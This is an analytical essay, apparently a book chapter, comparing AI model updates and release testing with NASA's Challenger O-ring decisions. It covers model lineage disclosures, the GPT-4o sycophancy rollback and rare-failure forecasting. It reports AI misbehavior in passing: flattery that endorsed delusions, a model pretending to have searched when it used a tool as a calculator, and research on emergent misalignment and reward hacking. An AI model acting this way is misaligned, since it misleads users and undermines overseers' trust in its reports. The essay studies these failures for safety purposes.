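The published documents offer only a little evidence on this question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety testing report, describes the approach to safety as similar to that for earlier models in the series and names GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline. That could be the start of a precedent. But OpenAI also treated the new model as the first in the series with "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and added safeguards accordingly, so comparing the model with its predecessor did not keep the company from treating it more strictly.

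The baseline for comparison can also change. In a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may vary. That is reasonable for customers, who want to compare a new model with the one they are using, but it makes drift harder to detect, because results listed under an older model's name may not describe the version OpenAI originally approved.

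### What a new version inherits

How much of the evidence about the old version applies to the new one depends on what the two have in common. The table roughly ranks the possible relationships between them from closest to most distant.

| Kind of update | What the new version inherits | How much earlier test results are worth |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or safeguards | All the weights | A lot for what the model can do, less for how the product behaves |
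| Further training of the current weights | The weights, in modified form | A good first guess that still needs checking |
| New post-training on an old pretrained model | The pretrained weights, usually with the specification and much of the training method | Fair for general knowledge, weak for tone, refusals and honesty |
| New pretraining with similar data and methods | Data, training method and specification | Useful for deciding which problems to look for |
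| New pretraining with different data and methods | The specification and the team | Very little about the model, something about the team's tests |

Inherited weights are the closest equivalent to NASA's reused steel cases. When a company trains the current weights further, the new model keeps, in some form, most of the numbers that produced the old behavior. Inherited data and training methods connect two versions more loosely. There is reason to expect similar habits in models trained on much the same text with much the same rewards, but those habits aren't copied directly from one model to the other.

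A shared specification is an even weaker link between versions, because it records what the company wants. If two contractors had built boosters to the same NASA requirements, damage to one contractor's seals would have been a warning about the other's only if the requirements were at fault. If only the team carries over, its past results are mainly evidence about the team. Engineers who correctly predicted how several very different models would behave have some reason to trust their methods on the next one.

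The order is not strict. A badly written instruction can change what users see more than weeks of further training would. A retrained model may behave almost exactly like its predecessor, since the developers were aiming for much the same thing both times.

### What companies disclose about ancestry

Readers of a release announcement have to work out which row of the table applies. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Under "Model dependencies", providers state whether the model is a modification of a general-purpose model already on the EU market and, if so, which one.

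OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) use the same wording. These models reached the EU market in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. Taken literally, the summaries mean that OpenAI released three models within nine months that weren't modified copies of any earlier model.

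However, The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, implies that GPT-5.2 used an older pretrained model. The two claims may be compatible. The form asks only about models already on the market, and a company can pretrain a model, keep it in-house, and build several products on it. Those products could share most of their ancestry without any of them being a modification of another. This is a guess, but it shows that we can't infer from OpenAI's answer whether two versions share a pretrained base.

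Even a model trained from scratch can inherit from its predecessors through its training data. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5.2 partly on text and other material generated by GPT-5, its o-series models and the GPT-4 family. For GPT-5.5 it lists GPT-5.4 among the sources, and for Astra it lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The company also said that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

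If GPT-5.5 had a bad habit and its answers were included in Astra's training data, Astra could pick up the habit even without inheriting any of GPT-5.5's weights. OpenAI filters its data for quality and safety, which should help with the habits it knows to look for. It doesn't say how much of the data came from earlier models, so outsiders can't tell how strongly those models influenced Astra this way.

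Google gives a more useful answer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemini 3 Pro does not modify any earlier model, and that every later model in the family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, is "based on" it. So a reader can at least tell that Gemini 3.5 Flash is related to Gemini 3 Pro, despite the jump in version number. But "based on" could mean that Google trained the same weights further or that it trained a separate model to imitate the original's answers, and these belong in different rows of the table.

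Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has only "Not applicable" under model dependencies. Presumably this means Opus 5 isn't a modification of another model on the market, which leaves the same gap as OpenAI's answer.

Many models have no summary to read. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab couldn't find any, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab grades summaries from A+ to F, and every one it has evaluated from OpenAI and Anthropic got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Those grades are mostly about information on training data, but the answers about ancestry aren't much better.

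A reviewer inside a company such as OpenAI can find out whether a new version shares a base model with the last one and decide which test results to rely on. Outsiders usually can't, so they should be careful about describing a series of releases either as small steps or as new systems.

### How much behavior changes between versions

Shared ancestry is only a clue to how similarly two versions will behave. Finding out requires giving both the same inputs and comparing the outputs. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) did this for six commercial systems that changed between 2020 and 2022. Three were image-labeling systems, and three were language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. These systems are very old, so the results are of historical interest, but the method separates two things that people easily confuse.

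For each input, the researchers subtracted the new version's error from the old version's error and called the difference *D*. The average of *D*, μ, shows whether the update helped overall. The standard deviation, σ, shows how much the update's effect varied across inputs. When every answer is simply right or wrong, σ² equals the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, minus μ². An update can therefore have a μ near zero and still change many answers, if the gains and losses cancel out.

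Google's image labeler was tested on almost 1.6 million questions about whether a given object was in a given picture. Between November 2020 and February 2022, its accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points, but about 3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That share is 0.172² + 0.007², where 0.172 is the standard deviation (σ) of the change in score per question, with right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0. Of the roughly 47,000 answers that changed, about 29,000 went from wrong to right and about 18,000 from right to wrong.

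The language models changed more. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose by 0.038 between March and November 2022, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. It did better on 21.2% of the questions and worse on 14%.

The losses were also concentrated in particular kinds of input. Eyuboglu and colleagues found 63 groups of similar inputs on which an update had made performance significantly worse, although five of the six updates improved average performance. For instance, Google's system became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at labeling people in black-and-white photographs, which would be a large change for a newspaper with an old photo archive.

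The study measured accuracy, which may not change in the same way as safety-related behavior. Its results also can't be matched to rows of the table, because the providers' release notes were too terse to show what had changed inside the systems.

Older research on image classifiers, which Eyuboglu and colleagues review, fits the table better. Fort and colleagues found that two models with the same architecture disagreed significantly in their predictions when only their random starting weights differed. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that models' errors became less alike as their training methods diverged. But Mania and colleagues found that classifiers with the same accuracy shared far more errors than they would if their predictions were independent. The same degree of overlap may not hold for today's language models, which go through much more post-training.

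A harm rate can stay the same from one model to the next while the harms behind it change, which matters when a company uses the rate as a limit. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 out of 1,000 test requests, and the company studies those ten, decides they are tolerable, and sets its limit at 1%. The next model also fails on 10 out of 1,000, but on ten different requests. It meets the limit, though nobody has decided that the new failures are tolerable. NASA's limit on erosion depth, by contrast, referred to the same kind of damage each time.

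### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one update in unusual detail because it went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon found it excessively flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this kind of behavior sycophancy.

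OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat dates to 29 April, the company blamed itself for paying too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is much more informative. Willison (2025), who had found the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

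By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For each one, developers tried many small adjustments separately, then combined them and tested the result. They did new post-training on a pretrained model, using several reward signals to score the model's answers, so each update belongs in the middle row of the table.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

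In review, the combined model generally did well on automated tests, including those for behavior, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody doing hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time and discouraged it in its behavior specification, but no test in the release process measured it.

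OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the vague unease of some experienced people. It relied on the numbers, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". It had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

By Sunday 27 April, the model's behavior was clearly a problem. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

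So a modest change in training can have broad effects. This version seemed to its developers like a small step, but it was a large one in a respect they weren't measuring. One lesson OpenAI drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Where the update resembles the O-ring decisions

The closest match is the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. In both cases, experienced people had a bad feeling they couldn't support with numbers, and the organization gave the numbers more weight. But Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, while OpenAI mentions only "subjective flags" from its testers.

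OpenAI's release rules worked in a similar way. Its blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. The release procedure had no step at which sycophancy could block the update, and as far as OpenAI's accounts show, nobody broke the procedure by approving it.

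The five-step O-ring sequence fits much less well, because this was more a failure to detect a danger than a reinterpretation of a known one. NASA's engineers accepted a flaw they had identified and analyzed. OpenAI's reviewers had a faint signal but never identified the flaw behind it, so they did not formally acknowledge sycophancy as a hazard or analyze how much of it would be tolerable.

There is no visible series of accepted deviations either. To call the episode normalization of deviance, we would want evidence that OpenAI noticed milder sycophancy in an earlier version, accepted it, and used that decision as the standard for April. This is possible given the earlier discussions of the risk, but OpenAI doesn't describe any such decision. Anyone who cites the update as an AI version of the O-ring story is assuming that decision, which is the most important part of the story.

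OpenAI's promises afterwards also went in the opposite direction from NASA's drift. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them is qualitative and the metrics look good.

The new tests could still set a precedent. Once OpenAI measures sycophancy, it has to decide how much is acceptable, and a later version just inside the limit could pass even though testers feel something is wrong with it.

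## What is known about the cause of an anomaly

In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers warned only that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. NASA's engineers had much more evidence, because they could take a returned booster apart, measure how much of an O-ring was missing, and work out how the hot gas had reached it.

Another objection to the analogy is that people at NASA accepted a flaw they could measure and explain, but usually nobody can say exactly why a language model does something odd. If the engineers accepted erosion because they thought they understood it, AI companies may not be able to normalize anomalies in the same way.

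The O-rings were easier to study than a language model, but the engineers' explanation of the O-ring damage was only partly right. Having an explanation also made the damage easier to accept.

### How the joint was supposed to seal

When a booster ignited, the rising pressure pushed on the putty in the joint, and the putty compressed the air in front of the primary O-ring. That air was supposed to force the ring into the gap between the two metal rims and close it. The backup ring was supposed to work the same way.

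The same pressure also bent the rims apart. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the gap between them opened fastest about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after ignition and was fully open by about 0.6 seconds. Ideally, the pressure would reach the O-ring within the first 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, while the gap was still small, because the ring might not seal if the pressure reached it later.

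Thiokol had based the design on the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. But in a Titan joint, the insulation of one case pressed tightly against the insulation of the next, so the O-ring didn't bear most of the pressure. The shuttle's joint had only putty in front of the O-ring, so the O-ring did bear most of it. In February 1979, Marshall engineers described the joint to a company that made O-rings. People there said the gap was larger than any they had seen and that NASA should consider a different type of seal.

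### What the engineers worked out

After the erosion of November 1981, Thiokol suspected that gas had come through holes in the putty. It started testing the idea in mid-1982 and reported the results in April 1983. NASA flew the shuttle three times in 1982, so its first acceptance of erosion did not depend on knowing the cause.

Engineers eventually found a good explanation for the O-ring erosion. A small hole in the putty let through a narrow jet of hot gas, which ate away one spot on the ring. Further tests in 1984 suggested that the damage was worse when the hole was smaller and the space between the putty and the ring was larger. This explained why the erosion was local and shallow, and why it appeared in only some joints.

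It also gave the engineers a reason to think the damage would stop by itself, because the gas flowed only until it had filled the space in front of the ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches applied if the primary O-ring sealed. If the ring didn't seal, the gas had another space to fill, so it flowed longer and removed more rubber. In February 1985, NASA's top-level review accepted the damage partly because of "limited exposure time".

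The engineers knew that a preflight check of the seals caused many of the holes in the putty. Workers pumped air into the space between the two O-rings, and the air could blow through the putty. NASA raised the pressure of this check from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, because the putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures. The share of flights with O-ring damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% at 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200.

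NASA's safety check was making the damage more common. When a commissioner raised this with Brian Russell, an engineering manager at Thiokol, he replied, "We realized that." The check presumably produced what Vaughan calls routine signals, where more erosion made people more confident.

The trade-off made some sense, because a stronger leak check could catch a ring that would not seal at all, which was worse than a ring with a shallow burn. But the engineers used their knowledge of the cause to decide which damage to accept, while work on eliminating the damage went slowly.

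### The damage that didn't fit

The theory covered a jet striking a ring that had already sealed, but something else happened on the January 1985 flight. The grease behind one primary ring had turned jet black over more than 100 degrees of the joint's circumference, and chemical analysis found remains of both putty and O-ring in it.

Boisjoly saw this as a different phenomenon, called blow-by. Gas had passed the ring before it sealed and was eroding the rubber while the ring was still closing the gap. He described it as a race between erosion and sealing, and said that a ring lost material much faster this way than under a jet.

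A bigger surprise came in June 1985, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The primary ring had never sealed, and the secondary ring had stopped the gas but lost 0.032 inches.

Mulloy and his colleagues concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start, and that the putty had hidden the fault because workers had checked that joint at only 100 pounds per square inch. They reasoned that checking every nozzle joint at 200 would prevent a repeat. The limit therefore stayed at 0.090 inches, on the condition that the ring sealed.

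Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis of the joints between the motor's segments should be suspect too. Mulloy answered that workers already checked those joints at the higher pressure. This answer is reasonable if a hidden leak was the only way a ring could fail to seal.

Boisjoly drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In a memo of 31 July 1985, he called NASA's willingness to keep flying "mistakenly accepted" and warned that the same thing could happen in a joint between segments, where the secondary ring might not save the shuttle. So when a measurement fell outside the predicted range, some people revised the theory and others stopped trusting it.

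### Cold rubber

By then Thiokol also had evidence about temperature, the factor that would matter most on the morning of the Challenger launch. After the cold flight in January, its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates, moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened, and checked whether the rubber expanded quickly enough to stay in contact with them.

| Temperature | What the O-ring did |
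|---|---|
| 100 °F | Stayed in contact with the plate |
| 75 °F | Lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| 50 °F | Had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test |

These results show that even at 75 °F the rubber was too slow to follow the metal on its own, since the real joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds. So the seal depended on gas pressure pushing the ring into place in time.

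The engineers had designed the test to learn about the secondary ring, and they interpreted the results with that question in mind. In a letter to Marshall that August, Russell wrote that the secondary ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds, would become less likely to seal after that, and would have only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds. He saw no reason to suspect that the primary ring would fail once ignition was over. When Thiokol presented its plans to Marshall in September, it discussed how quickly the secondary ring responded but didn't mention temperature.

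The engineers knew that cold slowed the rubber, and they had numbers for it almost eight months before the accident. But they had not connected this fact to their explanation of the erosion, which involved holes in putty.

The investigation after the accident found that the O-ring's ability to seal depended on both temperature and the starting gap in the joint. An O-ring at 75 °F returned to its shape five times faster than one at 30 °F. The Commission's investigators also tested small mock-ups of the joint with different starting gaps. With a gap of 0.020 inches, the ring sealed in most tests, even at 25 °F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, it failed at 25 °F and did not seal consistently without leaking until 55 °F.

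A tighter joint was less safe because a tightly squeezed O-ring filled its groove, leaving no room for gas to get behind it and push. When the gap opened, a cold ring stayed squashed instead of springing back as a warm one would. The joint that failed on Challenger probably had an average gap of about 0.004 inches.

In August 1985, a Thiokol supervisor recommended thicker shims and O-rings as quick ways to reduce the risk. Both would have squeezed the rings harder. Given the later tests, this could have made the seal worse in cold weather, although nobody tested that change on a full-size joint.

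The putty could also hold back the gas for a moment and then give way, so that pressure reached the ring after the gap had opened. In one test at 75 °F the delay was 0.53 seconds, and in tests at 20 °F it was 1.9 seconds. The Commission thought that people had not fully appreciated this effect before the accident. The holes in the putty, which caused the erosion, also tended to prevent this delay.

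Even with the wreckage and months of testing, the Commission could not fully explain how the putty behaved. It blamed a design that was too sensitive to a number of factors, including temperature, the dimensions of the parts and the reuse of the cases. An O-ring is much simpler than a language model, but its erosion could be only partly explained.

### How large was the safety margin?

At the hearings, Mulloy said that the O-rings had a margin of about two and a half. A member of the Commission's staff, Alton Keel, pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on a much smaller one. They were using different numbers:

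| What was compared | Erosion at which a ring still sealed in tests | Erosion compared with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst damage seen between segments | 0.125 in. | 0.053 in. | 2.4 |
| Worst damage predicted, as used in flight reviews | 0.095 in. | 0.090 in. | 1.06 |
| Nozzle joint opened in June 1985 | 0.125 in. | 0.171 in. | 0.7 |

The last row is a rough comparison because it involves a different joint and a ring that never sealed. Still, the same O-rings could have a comfortable margin, almost no margin or a negative one, depending on which damage counted as relevant.

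Feynman rejected the idea of a margin altogether in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. When officials were deciding whether Challenger could fly, they noted that the worst erosion on the cold January flight had gone only a third of the way to the center of the ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the center, so the officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

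Feynman replied that engineers use a safety factor to allow for surprises, for example by designing a bridge to carry three times the expected load. If a beam cracks under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so in his view the erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be a measure of safety.

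He also looked at the mathematical model behind the erosion estimates. The first part calculated how much heat the jet delivered to the rubber, using reasonable physics. The second part estimated how much rubber this heat removed, by fitting a curve to data on a similar material:

erosion = constant × heat^0.58

According to this formula, doubling the heat increases the erosion by only about half, and tripling the erosion would take more than six times the heat. Someone who trusted the formula would understandably feel safe with a damaged ring.

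The exponent of 0.58 came from fitting a curve to the data, not from understanding how the rubber burned. The measurements were scattered around the curve, some at twice its value and some at half. If the same scatter applied to the maximum of 0.090 inches, the real maximum could be 0.180 inches, far beyond any depth at which a ring had sealed in tests. Nobody could predict the strength of the jet either, because it depended on the holes in the putty. Blow-by also showed that a ring could fail without eroding through.

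Feynman didn't object to making such a model. He wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer".

Vaughan is right that the engineers had more than luck to rely on, which helps explain why the flights continued. That is compatible with Feynman's criticism that their analysis couldn't justify the confidence they placed in it.

### A second explanation that didn't help

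Feynman found that the shuttle's main engines had a history similar to that of the O-rings. Turbine blades in a fuel pump had developed cracks.

The original rule required two sample engines to run for twice as long as any engine would be allowed to run in service. NASA later applied this rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in the blades, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure, so the original rule would have limited blades to about half that time. The new rule allowed them to run for the full 1,375 seconds.

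The defense was that a crack takes time to grow into a break. If inspectors look for cracks after each flight and replace any cracked blades, the remaining blades should survive the next flight. No engine had ever failed, if only a broken blade counts as a failure.

Metal fatigue is much better understood than burning rubber, and Feynman admitted that the argument might be correct. But he asked how anyone knew that cracks *always* grew slowly enough. In some recent tests, cracks had appeared as early as 1,150 seconds.

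In both cases, engineers found a mechanism that seemed to control a result they had previously counted as a failure, then relaxed their definition of failure to a worse result. The mechanism was real each time, and it gave them a respectable reason for the change, which they might have struggled to find if they had been unable to explain the damage at all.

A partial explanation can also make a problem look solved. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings. In the conclusions reproduced by the Commission, they called for more tests to improve the erosion model and to establish "margins of safety for eroded O-rings", but they also said that existing data showed it was safe to keep flying. It is hard to see how the engineers could be confident that flying was safe while they were still working on the erosion model and the safety margins.

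That December, Russell asked for the erosion problem to be formally closed and gave 17 reasons, including test results and plans for future tests. NASA normally closed a problem after someone had fixed it and checked the fix, but Russell's team was still trying to solve this one. When asked why he wanted to close it, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

Marshall's records listed the O-ring problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy and a colleague testified that this was a clerical error and that they had rejected the request to close it. But because of the entry, the final reviews for the launch did not list the O-rings as an open launch constraint.

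### AI anomalies with a partly known cause

AI developers can sometimes trace an odd behavior to something in the training. For example, OpenAI tentatively attributed GPT-4o's flattery to the new mix of reward signals. This is roughly as informative as the shuttle explanation that "hot gas came through a hole in the putty", since both identify a cause and suggest what to change.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't predict how flattering a model could become under a given reward, or at what point the behavior would level off. NASA's engineers had a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, which they could compare with a test to argue that the O-ring would hold. An AI company that wanted to accept some sycophancy would have to rely on how often it showed up in tests.

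Research on more serious misbehavior has a similar gap. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialized set of examples) to write insecure code could make it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. That November, Anthropic reported broad misbehavior in models that had learned reward hacking, or cheating on a training task to get a high score.

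Experiments of this kind can establish a cause fairly well, because the researchers control what goes into the training and can compare models trained in different ways. A company that finds a strange behavior in a finished product has a harder job, because it has to work backward through a training process with many components that might interact.

The results also make it harder to set a limit the way NASA did. Deeper erosion on an O-ring meant more heat in the same place. In emergent misalignment, a narrow change in training affects areas that the training didn't cover, so knowing the cause is little help in finding the damage or predicting how bad it could get.

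Feynman's comments on the shuttle's main engines help explain why the cause of an anomaly is so hard to find. He contrasted engines built from separately tested parts with the shuttle's, which NASA designed and put together all at once. When a blade cracked in the finished engine, the crack had many possible causes, and separating them was very expensive. Large language models are a more extreme case because they have no separate part for honesty that developers could test before installing it.

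Developers have one advantage over the engine designers because they can run controlled comparisons on the whole system. If they can afford to, they can retrain the model without the suspected cause and see whether the behavior goes away. This can confirm a cause without explaining how it works inside the model.

### Does opacity make the concern greater?

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the theory comes from physical engineering, where people can inspect a part and measure the damage, and that with AI it is often unclear whether a behavior is an anomaly at all. They argue that this makes the concern greater, "since what cannot be seen cannot be corrected."

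Seeing a problem and correcting it don't obviously go together. NASA saw the O-ring erosion for years and didn't correct it. OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update within days by restoring the previous version, which didn't require knowing how the weights produced flattery.

The reply works better for behavior that nobody notices, since a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. But a company can't normalize such a flaw either. Vaughan's sequence starts when people recognize a signal as a possible danger and record it. If testers can't tell an anomaly from ordinary behavior, there is no recorded deviation to reinterpret. The company may be in more danger than NASA was, but the reason would be a failure to detect the anomaly rather than normalization.

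Opacity therefore supports the claim that AI companies are running risks they don't see, but it weakens the claim that they came to run those risks by normalizing deviance. Barkett and colleagues need both claims, and their reply supports only the first.

A stronger argument concerns the informal fixes that had become routine at Three Mile Island. The operators improvised because they could not get an accurate picture of what was happening inside the reactor. On this view, people can get used to a problem they can't explain, but only if something seems to make it go away.

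If an AI model kept inventing references, someone might add a line to its standing instructions telling it not to, and complaints would drop. If the next version did it again, someone might add a firmer line. After a few rounds, the team would treat this as the normal fix, and nobody would ask whether the training was at fault. Barkett and colleagues don't give an example of a company doing this, but it seems at least as plausible as a repeat of the O-ring reviews. The early shuttle flights support the comparison, since NASA accepted the first O-ring erosion before it had a tested explanation.

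It can still be reasonable to accept an anomaly without knowing its cause. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did for patients. A company could likewise have good evidence that a model rarely does something harmful without knowing why it does it. But past experience with aspirin applies to new tablets because they contain the same compound. A company that retrains a model from scratch can't assume that the old failure rate still applies, and if it doesn't know what caused the failures, it has little other basis for estimating the new one.

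Barkett and colleagues recommend treating interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, as a prerequisite for safety. More understanding would probably help, but the O-ring case suggests that the risky stage may come when researchers can explain most of a behavior and have a plausible story about the rest. The words "cause unknown" next to an unwanted behavior give a reviewer a reason to hesitate. The reviewer loses that reason when the team reports that it has identified the cause and expects the effect to stay small, as Thiokol did in its 1984 charts.

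## Whether failures recur where someone can see them

Thiokol could study burnt O-rings only because crews recovered the boosters, which came down by parachute in the Atlantic after each launch. The purpose of recovery was reuse, and the inspections were a useful side effect. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the plan was to use each steel case up to 20 times to save money.

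They produced a dated record of damage. The Commission's flight-by-flight table gives these totals for the 24 flights before Challenger's last:

| Period | Flights | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with O-ring damage, heat marks or soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 to December 1983 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| February to November 1984 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| January 1985 to January 1986 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

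The one gap is the flight of June 1982, when NASA lost the boosters at sea.

The Titan III rocket, on which Thiokol had based its design, provided much less information. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of United Space Boosters, told Marshall that the Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. But the Titan's motors weren't designed to be reused, and what he reported about gas reaching the O-rings came from motors fired on the ground. The flights mostly showed that the rocket hadn't failed. Engineers didn't see any burnt rings from Titan flights, so they had little chance to get used to them.

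Similarly, if an AI model's failures stay hidden or look different every time, the process that led to the Challenger disaster may never start.

### What a company can inspect

A stored conversation is the closest thing to a recovered booster. A company can also learn about failures from user complaints and from running the same tests on every version.

Complaints work well for detecting failures that users notice, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but badly for failures like the "calculator hacking" that appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and users who got the right sum had no reason to complain.

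Someone has to go through the logs to find such failures. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They had another model grade the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hate speech to lying about tools.

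The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, outside software that calls the models, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. It therefore misses most agents that act on real computer systems, and those agents can do the most direct damage.

Williams and colleagues also tried to do the inspection before release, using a method they call deployment simulation. They took the opening of a real conversation with an old version of the model, had the new version write the next answer, and graded it. After release, they could compare the predicted rates of misbehavior with the real ones.

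### The same question, different answers

An engineer can keep a burnt O-ring and examine it again later, but a developer who tries to reproduce a model's bad answer may get a good one.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, partly because it is usually set to pick its words with some randomness. Developers can turn the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely next word. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that even this doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Researchers gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New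 York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. So the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the server is.

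Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by forcing the same order for every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the output. In a test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for running language models. Companies can therefore remove this source of variation if they accept slower output. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that people who evaluate models often neglect numerical precision.

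A failure can recur even if the model's answers vary. If "New York City" were a dangerous answer, anyone who ran the prompt 1,000 times would see a failure rate of about 0.8% and could check the rate again on the next version. Shuttle engineers got used to O-ring damage even though it varied too. It appeared in different joints and at different depths, and 9 of the 23 inspected flights had none.

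Variation in a model's answers does more harm when there is only one report. If a user reports an alarming answer and the team gets a normal one on every retry, it's tempting to dismiss the first as a fluke.

### Failures too rare for a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of showing it. In a million real requests, it would happen about ten times.

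Jones and colleagues tried to get more information out of each test request. They didn't just check whether the model misbehaved. They estimated the probability *p* that it would, which is often above zero even for a request it nearly always refuses. For *n* requests with one answer each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

and a few requests with an unusually high *p* often account for most of it. The researchers converted each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten highest. Under fairly general assumptions, the highest score grows in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted that line to the small test and extended it to estimate the worst request in a much larger set.

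Researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within that range. Overall, 34% of forecasts were too low. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, which are now very old.

This is the best AI counterpart to erosion depth. A refused request looks like a clean flight, but a *p* of 0.001 shows that the model came closer to failing than it did on a request with a *p* of one in a billion. The method also extends a fitted curve well past the data, which is the weakness Feynman found in the erosion model. A factor of ten is decent accuracy for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude, but it is a small safety margin. The method also assumes that real users will send the same mix of requests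 as the testers.

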